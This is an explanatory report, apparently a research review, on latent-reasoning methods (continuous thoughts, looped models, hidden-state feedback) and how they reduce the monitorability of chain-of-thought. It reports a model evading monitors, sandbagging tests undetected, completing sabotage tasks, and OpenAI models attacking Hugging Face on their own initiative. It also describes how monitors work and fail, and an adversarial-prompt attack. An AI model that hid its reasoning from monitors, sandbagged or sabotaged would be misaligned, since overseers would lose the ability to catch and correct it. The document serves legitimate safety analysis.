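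This matters for monitoring because a company that checks millions of conversations would prefer to use a cheap model. Roytburg and colleagues found that their measure somewhat predicted how well weak monitors could check mathematics and logic, but was less predictive for questions that depend on facts. If only a model as strong as Astra can follow Astra's notes, monitoring costs more, and the company has to trust a monitor that may share Astra's faults.

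OpenAI's assessment changed during 2026. In March, its paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented this limitation as reassuring for safety. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its notes and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra concealed reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

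A model's written reasoning can become harder to monitor even if it stays in grammatical English, because it can leave out what the monitor needs to know. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that monitorability will keep declining as models become more intelligent, partly because they can do more of their reasoning without writing anything down.

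## How well do models that reason in vectors perform?

Since late 2024, researchers have also trained many small models to reason in vectors instead of in words. On school arithmetic, most of these models score below models of the same size that write out their steps, though the gap has narrowed. On some search puzzles, they score higher.

### Coconut

Most of this work builds on Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024).

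After the question, a special token switches the model into latent mode. The model runs a forward pass as usual, but the software feeds the last hidden state back in as the next input instead of picking a token and using its vector. After a fixed number of these continuous thoughts, a second special token switches the model back to text, and it writes the answer. For the pencil problem, the whole output might be six vectors and "49".

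A pretrained model has never received its own hidden states as input, so Hao and colleagues introduced them gradually. They started with written solutions and replaced one more step at each stage. With two continuous thoughts per step, the pencil problem would go through four stages:

1. The model learns to write all three equations and the answer.
2. Two continuous thoughts replace "23 × 17 = 391", and the model learns to write the rest.
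3. Four continuous thoughts replace the first two equations.
4. Six continuous thoughts replace all three, and the model writes only "49".

Training scores only the remaining text, so the first two vectors do not have to encode "23 × 17 = 391" as long as they help the model predict that text.

Hao and colleagues tried the method on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and on ProsQA, a logic test they created. A ProsQA question lists many statements of the form "every yumpus is a rempus" and asks what follows about a particular individual. The statements form a network with many dead ends, and the model has to find a path through it.

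| Version of GPT-2 | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Writes its reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answers immediately | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, with filler tokens in place of the vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Same stages, with nothing in place of the vectors | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Vectors from the start, without the stages | 14.4% | 76.1% |

On arithmetic, Coconut scored nine points below written reasoning but generated only a third as much, at 8.2 tokens and vectors per problem (including the answer) against 25. The vectors helped, since replacing them with filler tokens lowered accuracy by ten points. But an earlier method, which removes the written steps a few tokens at a time without replacing them, had reached 30%. Coconut's six extra passes therefore gained about four points over the best method that used neither vectors nor written steps.

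On ProsQA, Coconut scored almost 20 points higher than the model that wrote out its reasoning. That model often committed to a wrong branch and then produced a nonexistent link out of it. Coconut seemed to delay committing to a branch. In one example, it gave its highest probability, 33%, to "lempus" after the first continuous thought, but gave 87% to a category on a different branch after the second. Hao and colleagues compare this to the parallel search that the superposition theorem describes.

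The controls complicate this explanation. A model that went through the same stages without vectors scored 95.5%, so nearly all the gain came from training the model to search inside its ordinary layers. The pretrained models that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested also barely needed their continuous thoughts.

### Giving each vector a target

Without the stages, Coconut did slightly worse than a model that answers immediately. Later researchers therefore focused on teaching the model what its vectors should contain.

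*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes CODI, a method that Shen and colleagues introduced in 2025. CODI uses a teacher that writes out its reasoning to train a student that reasons in continuous thoughts. Training pushes the student towards the correct answer and, at chosen points, pushes its hidden states towards the teacher's. In the pencil problem, the teacher's hidden state just before "49" reflects all three equations, and the student has to reach a similar state without writing the equations.

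This still leaves most of the student's vectors without a target of their own. *MUX* (Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues, 2026) divides the written solution into short spans and trains each vector to represent one span. Passing a vector through the model's output layer should produce token probabilities that match a weighted mixture of the tokens in its span.

The weights have to preserve word order. With equal weights, "3 × 3" and "3 3 ×" would produce the same mixture, with two thirds of the weight on "3" and one third on "×". MUX instead gives each position 0.9 times the weight of the one before, so "3" gets 0.67 of the total in "3 × 3" and 0.70 in "3 3 ×", and the mixture identifies the original span. The unequal weights improved accuracy by only three points, probably because arithmetic steps are so regular that a model can guess the order. Having a target for each vector mattered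 more, as accuracy rose from 32.7% to 48.2% when the number of vectors with targets rose from none to six.

Suleymanzade and colleagues compared these methods on GSM8K, using models that had learned from solutions written as bare equations:

| Base model | Answers immediately | Coconut | CODI | MUX | Writes its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 19.1% | 34.1% | 43.7% | 48.1% | 44.1% |
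| Llama 3.2 1B | 30.9% | 45.3% | 55.6% | 56.7% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.3% | – | 60.8% | 65.0% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | – | 61.1% | 68.1% | 71.7% |

MUX beat written reasoning only on GPT-2, the weakest model, and trailed it by about four to six points on the others. It did better on some problems that differed from its training data. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 80.1%, compared with 73.1% for written reasoning. Suleymanzade and colleagues suggest that the extra targets keep the model from fitting its training problems too closely.

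The savings were modest because the written solutions were already short. Six vectors replaced about 14 tokens of equations, a 2.4-fold reduction. When the solutions used ordinary sentences, six vectors replaced about 35 tokens. These experiments provide little evidence about chains thousands of tokens long, where a more efficient method of reasoning would help most.

Models that reason in vectors again generally did better on search puzzles. In one, the model gets a list of numbers and puts a plus or minus sign in front of each to make the total as small as possible without going below zero. MUX scored 99.6%, Coconut 92.8% and written reasoning 84.6%. In another, where the model decides whether five cards can make 24, MUX scored 88.7%, written reasoning 84.3% and Coconut 78.6%. The model had only as many vectors as the search had levels, so it could not have checked every combination one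 at a time. But staged training explained most of Coconut's success on ProsQA, and Suleymanzade and colleagues did not include a control model trained in stages without vectors.

### Weak baselines and fragile results

In Coconut, CODI and MUX, the same question always leads to the same vectors, and the number of vectors is usually fixed. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Thought Flow*, let the model draw each vector at random from a range it has learned, and decide after each one whether to stop. The reward for a chain of *T* vectors is

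reward = answer quality × e^(−λ*T*)

where λ sets the charge for each vector. Ordinary reinforcement learning would look for the single best chain. Latent Thought Flow instead trains the model to produce every chain with a probability proportional to its reward. If λ is 0.1 and two chains lead to equally good answers, the model should produce a chain of three vectors about 1.35 times as often as a chain of six. This keeps several good ways of solving a problem available.

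With Llama 3.2 1B, Latent Thought Flow scored 37.1% on GSM8K using an average of 3.3 vectors. Zou and colleagues report 20.5% for Coconut and 15.7% for written reasoning, which took 120 tokens. On these figures, Latent Thought Flow was more than twice as accurate as written reasoning, in far fewer steps.

Differences in baseline make these results hard to compare. Suleymanzade and colleagues report that the same model scores 61.6% when fine-tuned to write out its reasoning and 30.9% when it answers immediately. CODI scores 13.3% in one paper and 55.6% in the other. These gaps are far larger than the differences between the methods, so a ranking that combines results from both papers would be meaningless. Latent Thought Flow beats the other vector methods that Zou and colleagues ran, but it scores well below the 61.6% that Suleymanzade and colleagues report for written reasoning.

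*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had learned to write long reasoning, answered 77% of a sample of GSM8K problems correctly. Zou and colleagues list 16% for the same model's written reasoning. CoLaR, a vector method built on that model, scored 27% in Chen, Li and colleagues' test, 50 points below the original model.

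Models that reason in vectors can also be easier to mislead. Chen, Li and colleagues put five extra tokens in front of each question, chosen with full access to the model's internals to produce a wrong answer. CODI's accuracy fell from 56.0% to 3.9%. Llama 3.2 1B, the model CODI was built on, reasoned in writing, and its accuracy fell from 40.7% to 25.3%. Ordinary users would not produce this worst-case attack by accident, but unrelated sentences containing numbers, which could easily appear in a real question, also caused a notable drop in accuracy.

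### Mixtures of tokens

A less drastic change is to feed back a mixture of ordinary tokens, often called a *soft token*. If the model gives "391" a probability of 60% and "381" a probability of 40%, the next input is

0.6 × (vector for "391") + 0.4 × (vector for "381").

The model was trained on both vectors, so a mixture of them should be closer to its usual inputs than a raw hidden state is. But the mixture is useful only when more than one next token is likely, which was rare in the large model that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues examined.

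Reinforcement learning might teach a model to use mixtures better. Butt and colleagues (2025) trained models this way, treating soft tokens as choices that the reward could change, and studied how stable the training was. Their approach addresses a weakness of continuous thoughts, which is that reinforcement learning needs to compare varied attempts and a plain hidden state provides no variation.

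### A return to separate symbols

Other researchers have replaced continuous vectors with symbols that the model can sample like words. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) add 64 new tokens to a model's vocabulary, with names such as "TOKEN_A" and no initial meaning. In their method, Abstract Chain-of-Thought, the model writes up to 128 of these tokens before it answers in ordinary text.

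Training gives the new tokens a use by making them a bottleneck between a written solution and the answer. In the first phase, the model sees the question, the written solution, a string of new tokens and the answer. It can use the written solution when computing the new tokens, but it can use only the question and the new tokens when predicting the answer, so anything useful in the solution has to pass through the new tokens. In the next phase, the model learns to produce the new tokens from the question alone. After three rounds of both phases, reinforcement learning improves the results.

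Abstract Chain-of-Thought was tested with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. It scored 90.8% with an average of 144 tokens, including the answer. The same model trained to write its reasoning scored 92.6% with 1,671 tokens. Abstract Chain-of-Thought therefore used 11.6 times fewer tokens and scored less than two points lower, the best trade-off of any method in this section. However, a version that learned to do without written steps came fairly close, scoring 88.6% with 169 tokens.

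Each new token is one of 64, so as a symbol it can carry only log₂ 64 = 6 bits, about a third of the capacity of an ordinary token. The saving therefore did not come from packing more information into each symbol. Each token also adds a forward pass and a set of vectors in the key-value cache, and much of the reasoning may happen there. But the symbols matter too. When Ramji and colleagues shuffled them, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, about where the model had started before training.

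On AIME, a harder mathematics exam, the saving was smaller. Abstract Chain-of-Thought scored 24.4% with 3,438 tokens, compared with 25.6% and 9,343 tokens for written reasoning. At most 128 of its tokens can be the new abstract ones, so the model wrote more than 3,300 tokens of ordinary text after its abstract reasoning. The model apparently went back to working in words when the problem was hard enough. Ramji and colleagues also switched off Qwen's "thinking mode" in all these tests, so the comparison does not include the model's best written reasoning.

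Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, build a larger code from images of text. Their method, Discrete Latent Reasoning, turns each written solution into an image, which a program designed to read documents compresses into a short series of vectors. The method then replaces each vector with the nearest of about 10,000 standard vectors. These standard vectors become new tokens that the language model learns to write.

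On GSM8K, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B scored 62.2% with about 6 of these tokens, 83.1% with about 120 tokens of written reasoning, and 27.4% when it answered immediately. A related 8-billion-parameter model scored 54.0% on MATH-500 with 30 of these tokens, compared with 69.4% with 311 tokens of text. This method reduces the number of tokens more than MUX does, but it also loses more accuracy.

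People can't read either code. Chang and colleagues trained a separate decoder to turn their tokens back into rough English. It often recovers the right calculation but gets details wrong, such as "miles" for "meters". Under Sheffield and colleagues' rule, both codes add as much opaque serial depth as the same number of vectors. A company that used either code would therefore get much of the efficiency of latent reasoning, and the same loss of readable text, without using continuous thoughts.

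### Why vectors are hard to train

Written text has a large advantage in training because all of its tokens are known in advance. A model can be trained to predict every token of a 300-token solution in a single forward pass. A continuous thought can't be computed until the model has produced the one before it, so training Coconut with *n* continuous thoughts takes *n* + 1 sequential passes, or 301 passes for 300 thoughts. A chip that could process the whole written solution at once is idle for most of that time.

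Some methods reduce the wait by guessing all the vectors at once and then correcting them together a few times. One version of MUX produces 24 vectors in three such rounds. With Llama 3.2 1B and solutions in ordinary sentences, it scored 57.2%, four points above written reasoning. This shows that a model doesn't always have to produce vectors in strict order, though 24 is still a short chain.

Long chains can also weaken the training signal or make it unstable. To improve the first vector, training has to trace its effect on the answer through every later step, and each step scales the signal. If each step shrinks the signal by a fifth, about 1% is left after 20 steps (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01). If each step enlarges it by a fifth, it grows 38-fold and training becomes unstable. Giving every vector its own target, as MUX does, avoids this problem. But the targets come from written solutions, so the model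 learns to compress written reasoning and has less chance to find a better method.

Reinforcement learning could search for better ways to reason, but it needs attempts that differ. A model that writes text samples each token from a probability distribution, so 20 attempts at a problem can differ, and training can make the tokens in the successful ones more likely. Plain continuous thoughts are not sampled, so all 20 attempts would contain the same vectors, and training would have no probabilities to raise or lower. According to *SLPO*, most latent reasoners still only imitate because they lack these probabilities and use a fixed number of steps.

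Adding randomness, as Latent Thought Flow does, makes reinforcement learning possible, but it is still difficult. When Zou and colleagues trained their model with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, it averaged 47.5% across three tests and used 12 vectors per problem. Their own method averaged 59.7% with two vectors. *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* (2025) tested both GRPO and a method designed for latent steps, and the resulting models still did worse at mathematics than models that reason in writing.

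Pretraining also puts reasoning in vectors at a disadvantage. A language model is trained on vast numbers of explanations, proofs and worked examples, and it can use the habits it learned from them when it writes its reasoning. Pretraining includes no examples of reasoning in vectors, so fine-tuning on a few hundred thousand arithmetic problems has to teach the model to do it, and may damage the habits it already has. In Chang and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3-4B scored 16.9% with Coconut, compared with 27.4% when it answered immediately. The Coconut figure comes from an earlier paper and may partly reflect poor tuning, but CoLaR's 50-point loss suggests the same problem.

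### Does reinforcement learning remove the obstacle?

People who expect vectors to replace text argue that the first of these problems doesn't put vectors at a disadvantage in reinforcement learning, because even a model that reasons in text has to generate its attempts one token at a time. As developers devote a larger share of their computing to reinforcement learning and less to pretraining, the advantage of text shrinks.

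The reply is right about generating attempts, but the model also has to learn from each attempt. A text model can process a finished attempt in one parallel pass. A vector model has to repeat the chain step by step or reuse the vectors saved during the attempt. Reusing them is faster, but training then treats them as fixed and doesn't account for how changing an earlier vector would have changed later ones. If the vectors came from a slightly older copy of the model, they also differ slightly from those the current model would produce.

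Reinforcement learning also has to start from latent reasoning that already works. Abstract Chain-of-Thought scored 90.8% on MATH-500 with both phases of preparation and 82.0% with reinforcement learning alone, slightly less than the untrained model. For Discrete Latent Reasoning, skipping the imitation stage cut accuracy on GSM8K from 63.3% to 21.4% in a 4-billion-parameter model. Without preparation, the models had no useful behavior for the reward to strengthen. The missing probability was not the cause, because both methods use symbols that are easy to sample.

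Reinforcement learning's share of training may not keep growing either. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses results from OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from using 100 times more compute on each answer. The rapid growth so far was affordable because it started from a very low base, but Ord expects further growth on that scale to become impractical soon.

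This weakens the reply, but it also gives developers more reason to pursue latent reasoning. Ord argues that if reinforcement learning stops delivering gains for little compute, most further progress from this approach will require models to use many times more reasoning tokens per answer. A method that cut the compute needed for each answer's reasoning by several times would then be more valuable, even if training with it took a lot of compute.

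### Sending the hidden state along with the word

Coconut removes the words and sends vectors in their place. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, keep the words and send the vector as well. Their model writes ordinary text, but every time it produces a token, it also passes its last hidden state to the next step. The next input is

(*W*ₕ**h**) × σ(*W*ₑ**e**)

where **h** is the last hidden state, **e** is the vector for the token just written, and *W*ₕ and *W*ₑ are tables of learned numbers. The function σ turns each number in the second part into a value between 0 and 1. The token thus acts as a set of valves that control how much of each part of the hidden state gets through.

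When the model writes "391", the bottom layer receives both the token and the state that produced it, which might include a plan for the next step or uncertainty about the multiplication. This repeats at every token, so information can pass from the start of the response to the end without appearing in the text.

The extra calculation adds less than 1% to the cost of each token. Training is harder, because each input now depends on the previous hidden state. Wang and colleagues get around this by processing the same text several times:

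1. The first pass is ordinary training, with all tokens processed in parallel.
2. The hidden states from that pass move one position to the right, combine with the tokens there and become the inputs to a second parallel pass.
3. A third pass does the same with the hidden states from the second.

Each extra pass lets information travel one token further. With only two passes, the model became unstable when the feedback ran for longer than it had in training. When just 3% of the training batches used three passes, the model stayed stable through 1,000 rounds of feedback. Wang and colleagues do not know why three is enough.

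They also run the first 75% of pretraining as normal and add these passes only after that. Their two schedules use 1.28 and 1.5 times the compute of normal pretraining. A developer who used half of all training compute for pretraining would therefore use 14% to 25% more compute overall, if the later stages needed the same amount as before.

The largest models in these experiments have 1 billion parameters and were trained on 400 billion tokens. The table compares the version whose schedule uses more compute with two standard models of the same size, after all three were trained to follow instructions.

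| Test | Standard, 400 billion tokens | Full-bandwidth, 400 billion tokens | Standard, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 68.4% | 70.7% | 70.1% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 46.4% | 49.0% | 47.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 44.9% | 46.4% | 50.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 40.3% | 41.4% | 41.9% |

The gains are small but consistent, and they come without the loss of accuracy that accompanied Coconut's savings. In mathematics, the full-bandwidth model slightly outscored a standard model trained on two and a half times as much text. The fairest comparison would be a standard model trained with the same compute, about 600 billion tokens' worth, which would probably score between the two in the table.

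The effect on reasoning length is less clear. Before instruction training, the feedback often led to shorter written solutions, as expected if some of the reasoning happens in the hidden state. This effect weakened after the model was trained on solutions from ordinary models. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model learned from these examples to write out every step again, and that training it on its own solutions would preserve the shorter style. They have not tested this or trained the model with reinforcement learning.

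The design also does not yet work with multi-token prediction, which speeds up a model by producing several tokens per step, so a provider that relies on that method could lose more speed than it gained by adopting the design. Reloading an old conversation takes extra passes because the saved text does not include the hidden states, though three passes recover them almost exactly.

The text would look normal to someone monitoring the model, but it would show less of the model's reasoning. The models in this experiment have 24 layers, so with the feedback, a 1,000-token response allows a chain of 24,000 layers that never depends on the words alone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this would make written reasoning harder to monitor, and suggest tools that read the hidden states directly.

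Similar designs are appearing quickly. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), a group that also includes Microsoft researchers, similarly pass a hidden state from an upper layer to the next token. Wang and colleagues list four more designs from the same year. A developer could also adopt this approach more easily than Coconut, because it can start from a partly trained ordinary model and needs only small changes to the software that runs the model.

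No frontier developer is publicly known to use continuous thoughts or full-bandwidth feedback in a released model. The vector methods described here have been tested on models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the full-bandwidth transformer on models with 1 billion. But leading companies publish little about how they build their models, and users could not easily detect full-bandwidth feedback because the model would still write ordinary text.

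## Do looped models move reasoning out of the text?

A *looped model* runs some of its layers several times before it emits each word, so it can do more work per word and may need fewer words. It still writes ordinary words, unlike a model that uses continuous thoughts, which skips the words between one reasoning step and the next. Developers have released looped models with up to 20 billion parameters, and in September 2026 a news report claimed that OpenAI had used the design in Astra.

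### Running the same layers again

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, describe Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. Huginn stores only eight layers. Two opening layers turn the text into vectors, four middle layers form a block that the model repeats, and two closing layers turn the result into token probabilities. To produce a token, the model goes through these steps:

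1. The opening layers read the text and produce a set of vectors, **e**.
2. The software creates a second set of vectors, **s**₀, and fills it with random numbers.
3. The block combines **e** with **s**₀ and computes a better set, **s**₁.
4. The block combines **e** with **s**₁ to compute **s**₂, and so on. In general, **s**ᵢ = *R*(**e**, **s**ᵢ₋₁), where *R* stands for the block's four layers.
5. After *r* loops, the closing layers turn **s**ᵣ into a probability for every possible next token.

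With 32 loops, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. On the pencil problem, such a model might compute 23 × 17 in its early loops and do the subtraction and division in its later loops, then write "49" with no intermediate text.

The block receives **e** on every loop so that it keeps working on the same question. Geiping and colleagues compare this to numerical methods that gradually improve a guess and need the data at every step.

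During training, the software picked the number of loops at random, with an average of 32 and occasional much higher values. This lets whoever runs the finished model choose how many loops to use. The first attempts failed in two different ways. In one, the vectors for all the tokens became identical. In the other, the block learned to ignore its own previous output, so the model predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one. The third attempt, which used a different arrangement inside each layer and smaller training steps, ran successfully for almost 800 billion tokens.

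The software can also stop looping early by converting the vectors into token probabilities after each loop and stopping once those probabilities barely change. Questions about moral scenarios took 3.5 more loops on average than high-school mathematics, and stopping early hardly affected the model's score on a conversation test (5.56 against 5.63). A monitor could use the same conversion to record the most probable token after each loop, but this record would reveal little about why the prediction changed.

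### What looping saves

Looping mainly saves the memory that holds a model's parameters. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* illustrates this with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs its 22 layers twice. Each token goes through 44 layers, but the model stores parameters for only 22.

The saving is much larger for Huginn. Its opening and closing layers have 1.5 billion parameters and its looped block has another 1.5 billion, so running it with 32 loops takes as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 1.5 + 32 × 1.5 ≈ 50 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, Huginn takes up 7 gigabytes and the ordinary model takes up 100. Smaller models also need less communication between chips during training.

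Looping does not save arithmetic, because the chips still do the work of all 132 layers. It does not normally save cache memory either, because the block's input changes on every loop, so each loop needs its own entries in the key-value cache. If every layer of Huginn stores two full-width vectors per token, 32 loops take about 2.8 megabytes per token. At that rate, a text of 4,096 tokens needs 11 gigabytes, which is more than the model itself. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) adds that looping makes users wait longer, since each loop has to finish before the next one starts.

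Looped models can also store fewer facts. Huginn scored 38% on a set of elementary science questions and 49% when the prompt included a relevant fact, and this gain was larger than that of most ordinary models in the comparison. Raschka describes a 2025 study in which looping improved models' multi-step mathematics but barely changed how much they could memorize. A company that wants a knowledgeable model therefore still has to pay for more parameters.

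### How many loops are worth the cost?

Huginn's scores on three multiple-choice science tests, where guessing gives 25%, show how the benefit shrinks as loops are added:

| Loops | ARC, easy questions | ARC, hard questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9% | 24.1% | 47.1% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 23.0% | 84.8% |
| 8 | 66.1% | 32.5% | 91.5% |
| 16 | 68.4% | 34.4% | 93.6% |
| 32 | 69.9% | 38.2% | 93.5% |

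Going from 8 loops to 32 takes almost four times the computation and adds two to six points. Extra loops helped more when the model had more to process. On the hard ARC questions, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained only the question, but after 32 when it also contained 25 to 50 worked examples. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from zero with one loop to 42% with 32. Huginn wrote out its steps in that test, so the loops added to its written reasoning rather than replacing it.

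Geiping and colleagues also trained the same eight layers without looping. After each version had been trained on 180 billion tokens, the one without looping solved 2% of the GSM8K problems and the looped one solved 10%. But the looped version did about 16 times as much computation per token when run, so the comparison doesn't show whether a larger ordinary model would have been a better use of the compute.

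Given *N* times the training compute, developers have generally got better results by multiplying a model's parameters by *N* than by looping it *N* times, according to *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own models, called Loopie, are an exception. The larger one is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which contains many alternative sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token, so about 2 billion of its 20 billion parameters are used for any one token. With two loops, Loopie substantially outperformed ordinary models trained with the same compute.

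| Model | Loops | Layers run per token | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, 3.5 billion parameters | 32 | 132 | Roughly level with an early ordinary model of 7 billion |
| Ouro, 2.6 billion | 4 | 192 | Matches or beats much larger ordinary models on reasoning tests |
| Nanbeige4.2, 3 billion | 2 | 44 | A third loop helped slightly but was not worth its cost |
| Loopie, 20 billion | 2 | Not given here | Beats ordinary models trained with the same compute |

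Ouro, a looped model from ByteDance, can use the output of an earlier loop for an easy token. But Raschka found that the released software computes all four loops before choosing an output, so this saves no computation.

*SMELT* (2026) makes the most careful comparison, matching looped and ordinary models on compute per token, total parameters and cache size. The looped models run the middle half of their layers twice, so each token goes through one and a half times as many layers. To keep compute per token equal, the layers must be narrower, by about 18% if a layer's arithmetic grows with the square of its width. Extra experts then restore the lost parameters. Raschka reports that, in experiments with models of up to 54 billion parameters, this design reached the same prediction quality with an estimated 6.8% to 18% less training compute.

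*SMELT* also found that two loops worked best, as did Gao and colleagues. This may partly reflect current training methods, since more loops tend to make training unstable. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) presents a recipe for using more loops. Its tests on small models ran ten layers up to six times, with fewer experts per pass to keep the total arithmetic nearly constant.

A model that loops at full width uses more compute per token than an ordinary model, so it saves compute overall only if it shortens its reasoning text enough to make up the difference. A narrower model with two loops, like *SMELT*'s, uses about the same compute per token as an ordinary model, so any shortening saves compute. But *SMELT* measured how well models predict text, and a better predictor does not necessarily write shorter reasoning.

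### The report about Astra

In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that recurrent depth, another name for looping, had improved OpenAI's forthcoming model but would make it and others like it reveal less of their thinking. The article cited a person with knowledge of Astra's development and compared OpenAI's approach to Huginn's. It reported that the effect on Astra was not necessarily significant, and that the larger worry was what would happen if developers pushed the technique further.

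Many safety researchers reacted within hours, and *astra is hard to monitor*, a long analysis of the episode, collects their posts. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that this might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. Greenblatt noted that the looping seemed limited, but mainly feared that OpenAI would scale it up until the model reasoned almost entirely without text. Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris argued that OpenAI could now greatly increase the number of loops. Doing so could be easy. A version of Huginn trained with an average of 32 loops scored 47% on GSM8K when Geiping and colleagues ran it with 64, without further training. A model trained with a fixed number of loops might not adapt so well.

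The timing added to the alarm. In July, several of OpenAI's models had attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative, and investigators had relied on the models' written reasoning to work out what happened. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network made this point to Kahn (2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*) and called the reported design "potentially reckless". Constantin (2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*) noted that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitoring. That paper also cited Huginn as an example of latent reasoning.

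Pachocki replied about four hours after the story broke, writing that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Pachocki added that confused reporting could itself start a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, had called the news very bad if true, but called the clarification great news. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but thought there was a serious risk of sliding towards many loops.

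Pachocki's statement sets an upper limit on looping in Astra but does not confirm that there is any. The limit is relative to GPT-4, whose number of layers OpenAI has not published. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, Astra could have up to 200, counting repeats. That might mean 100 layers run twice, 50 run four times, or 200 ordinary layers run once. Raschka makes the same point but considers looping highly likely. Kahn writes that OpenAI researchers acknowledged limiting the use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which would confirm that Astra uses it. The posts by OpenAI staff that *astra is hard to monitor* quotes do not confirm this. Two of them deny that OpenAI has built a neuralese or fully recurrent model, and in a third, Joshua Achiam declines to confirm or deny anything.

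There is even less evidence that looping made Astra cheap to run. Kahn writes that studies have shown looped models matching ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, but does not name the studies. Savings of that size are plausible for stored parameters, but far exceed *SMELT*'s estimate for compute. Astra does use fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach the same accuracy. But Raschka notes that the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results. More capable models use fewer tokens because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, with or without loops. Raschka thinks that better training methods and data account for most of Astra's improvement.

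### What the system card measured

OpenAI's system card for Astra compares the *recall* of three kinds of monitor, which is the share of bad behaviour each catches. One reads only the model's notes, another reads only its actions and outputs, and the third reads both. OpenAI uses the third kind in practice, and AISI describes it as typical.

The monitor that read only the notes caught less with Astra than with Sol, largely because Astra wrote fewer notes, but the monitor that read only actions caught more. Tomek Korbak, who worked on the tests at OpenAI, wrote that monitors with access to both still worked reliably. Losing information from the notes is most serious for behaviour that leaves no trace in actions, such as deliberately doing badly on a test.

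OpenAI also measured *controllability*, which is how well a model can follow instructions about the content or form of its notes. High controllability is a bad sign for monitoring, because a model that can shape its notes on request might also be able to keep something out of them. When notes were 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

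When Astra had information about a monitor and its task included something harmful, it also shortened its notes more than it otherwise would, and it sometimes evaded a monitor that read only the notes. OpenAI asked Astra to be easier to monitor, but this did not help.

Astra could not hide complex reasoning, though. In one test, OpenAI gave it a secret mathematics problem to solve alongside its main task. Astra solved such problems, but a monitor with full access, looking for irrelevant mathematics, detected the work every time. OpenAI infers that the danger may be largely limited to harmful tasks that need no written reasoning. *astra is hard to monitor* objects that a model can also write down the innocent parts of a harmful plan without alerting a monitor.

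The cause of the decline is in dispute. Korbak attributed it to a jump in intelligence and ruled out architectural changes and direct training pressure on the notes. *astra is hard to monitor* accepts that greater capability explains much of the change but argues that the drop is too large to fit the earlier trend. It suggests other possible causes, including looping, accidental pressure on the notes during training, and pretraining data that now contains many descriptions of how companies monitor their models. If Korbak is right, the outlook is worse, because a company can more easily remove a loop than stop making its models more intelligent.

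Pachocki (2026) gave a broader explanation in *An Alien Mind* on 6 September. He wrote that models' reasoning now blends with communication and tool use, which companies have to supervise, so it is harder to keep training from shaping the written reasoning. He added that models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and that better pretraining lets them do more without writing out their steps.

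### How much fits into one pass

The no-CoT time horizon measures this last ability directly. It is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time without writing any reasoning. Suppose a model solves 80% of one-minute problems and 20% of nine-minute problems. If its success rate falls by the same number of percentage points each time the length triples, it solves 50% of three-minute problems, so its horizon is three minutes.

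*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that the time horizon of leading models working without chain of thought has doubled about once a year. Among open models, having 1.3 times as many layers was associated with a doubled horizon. That figure is uncertain because models with more layers usually differ in other ways too.

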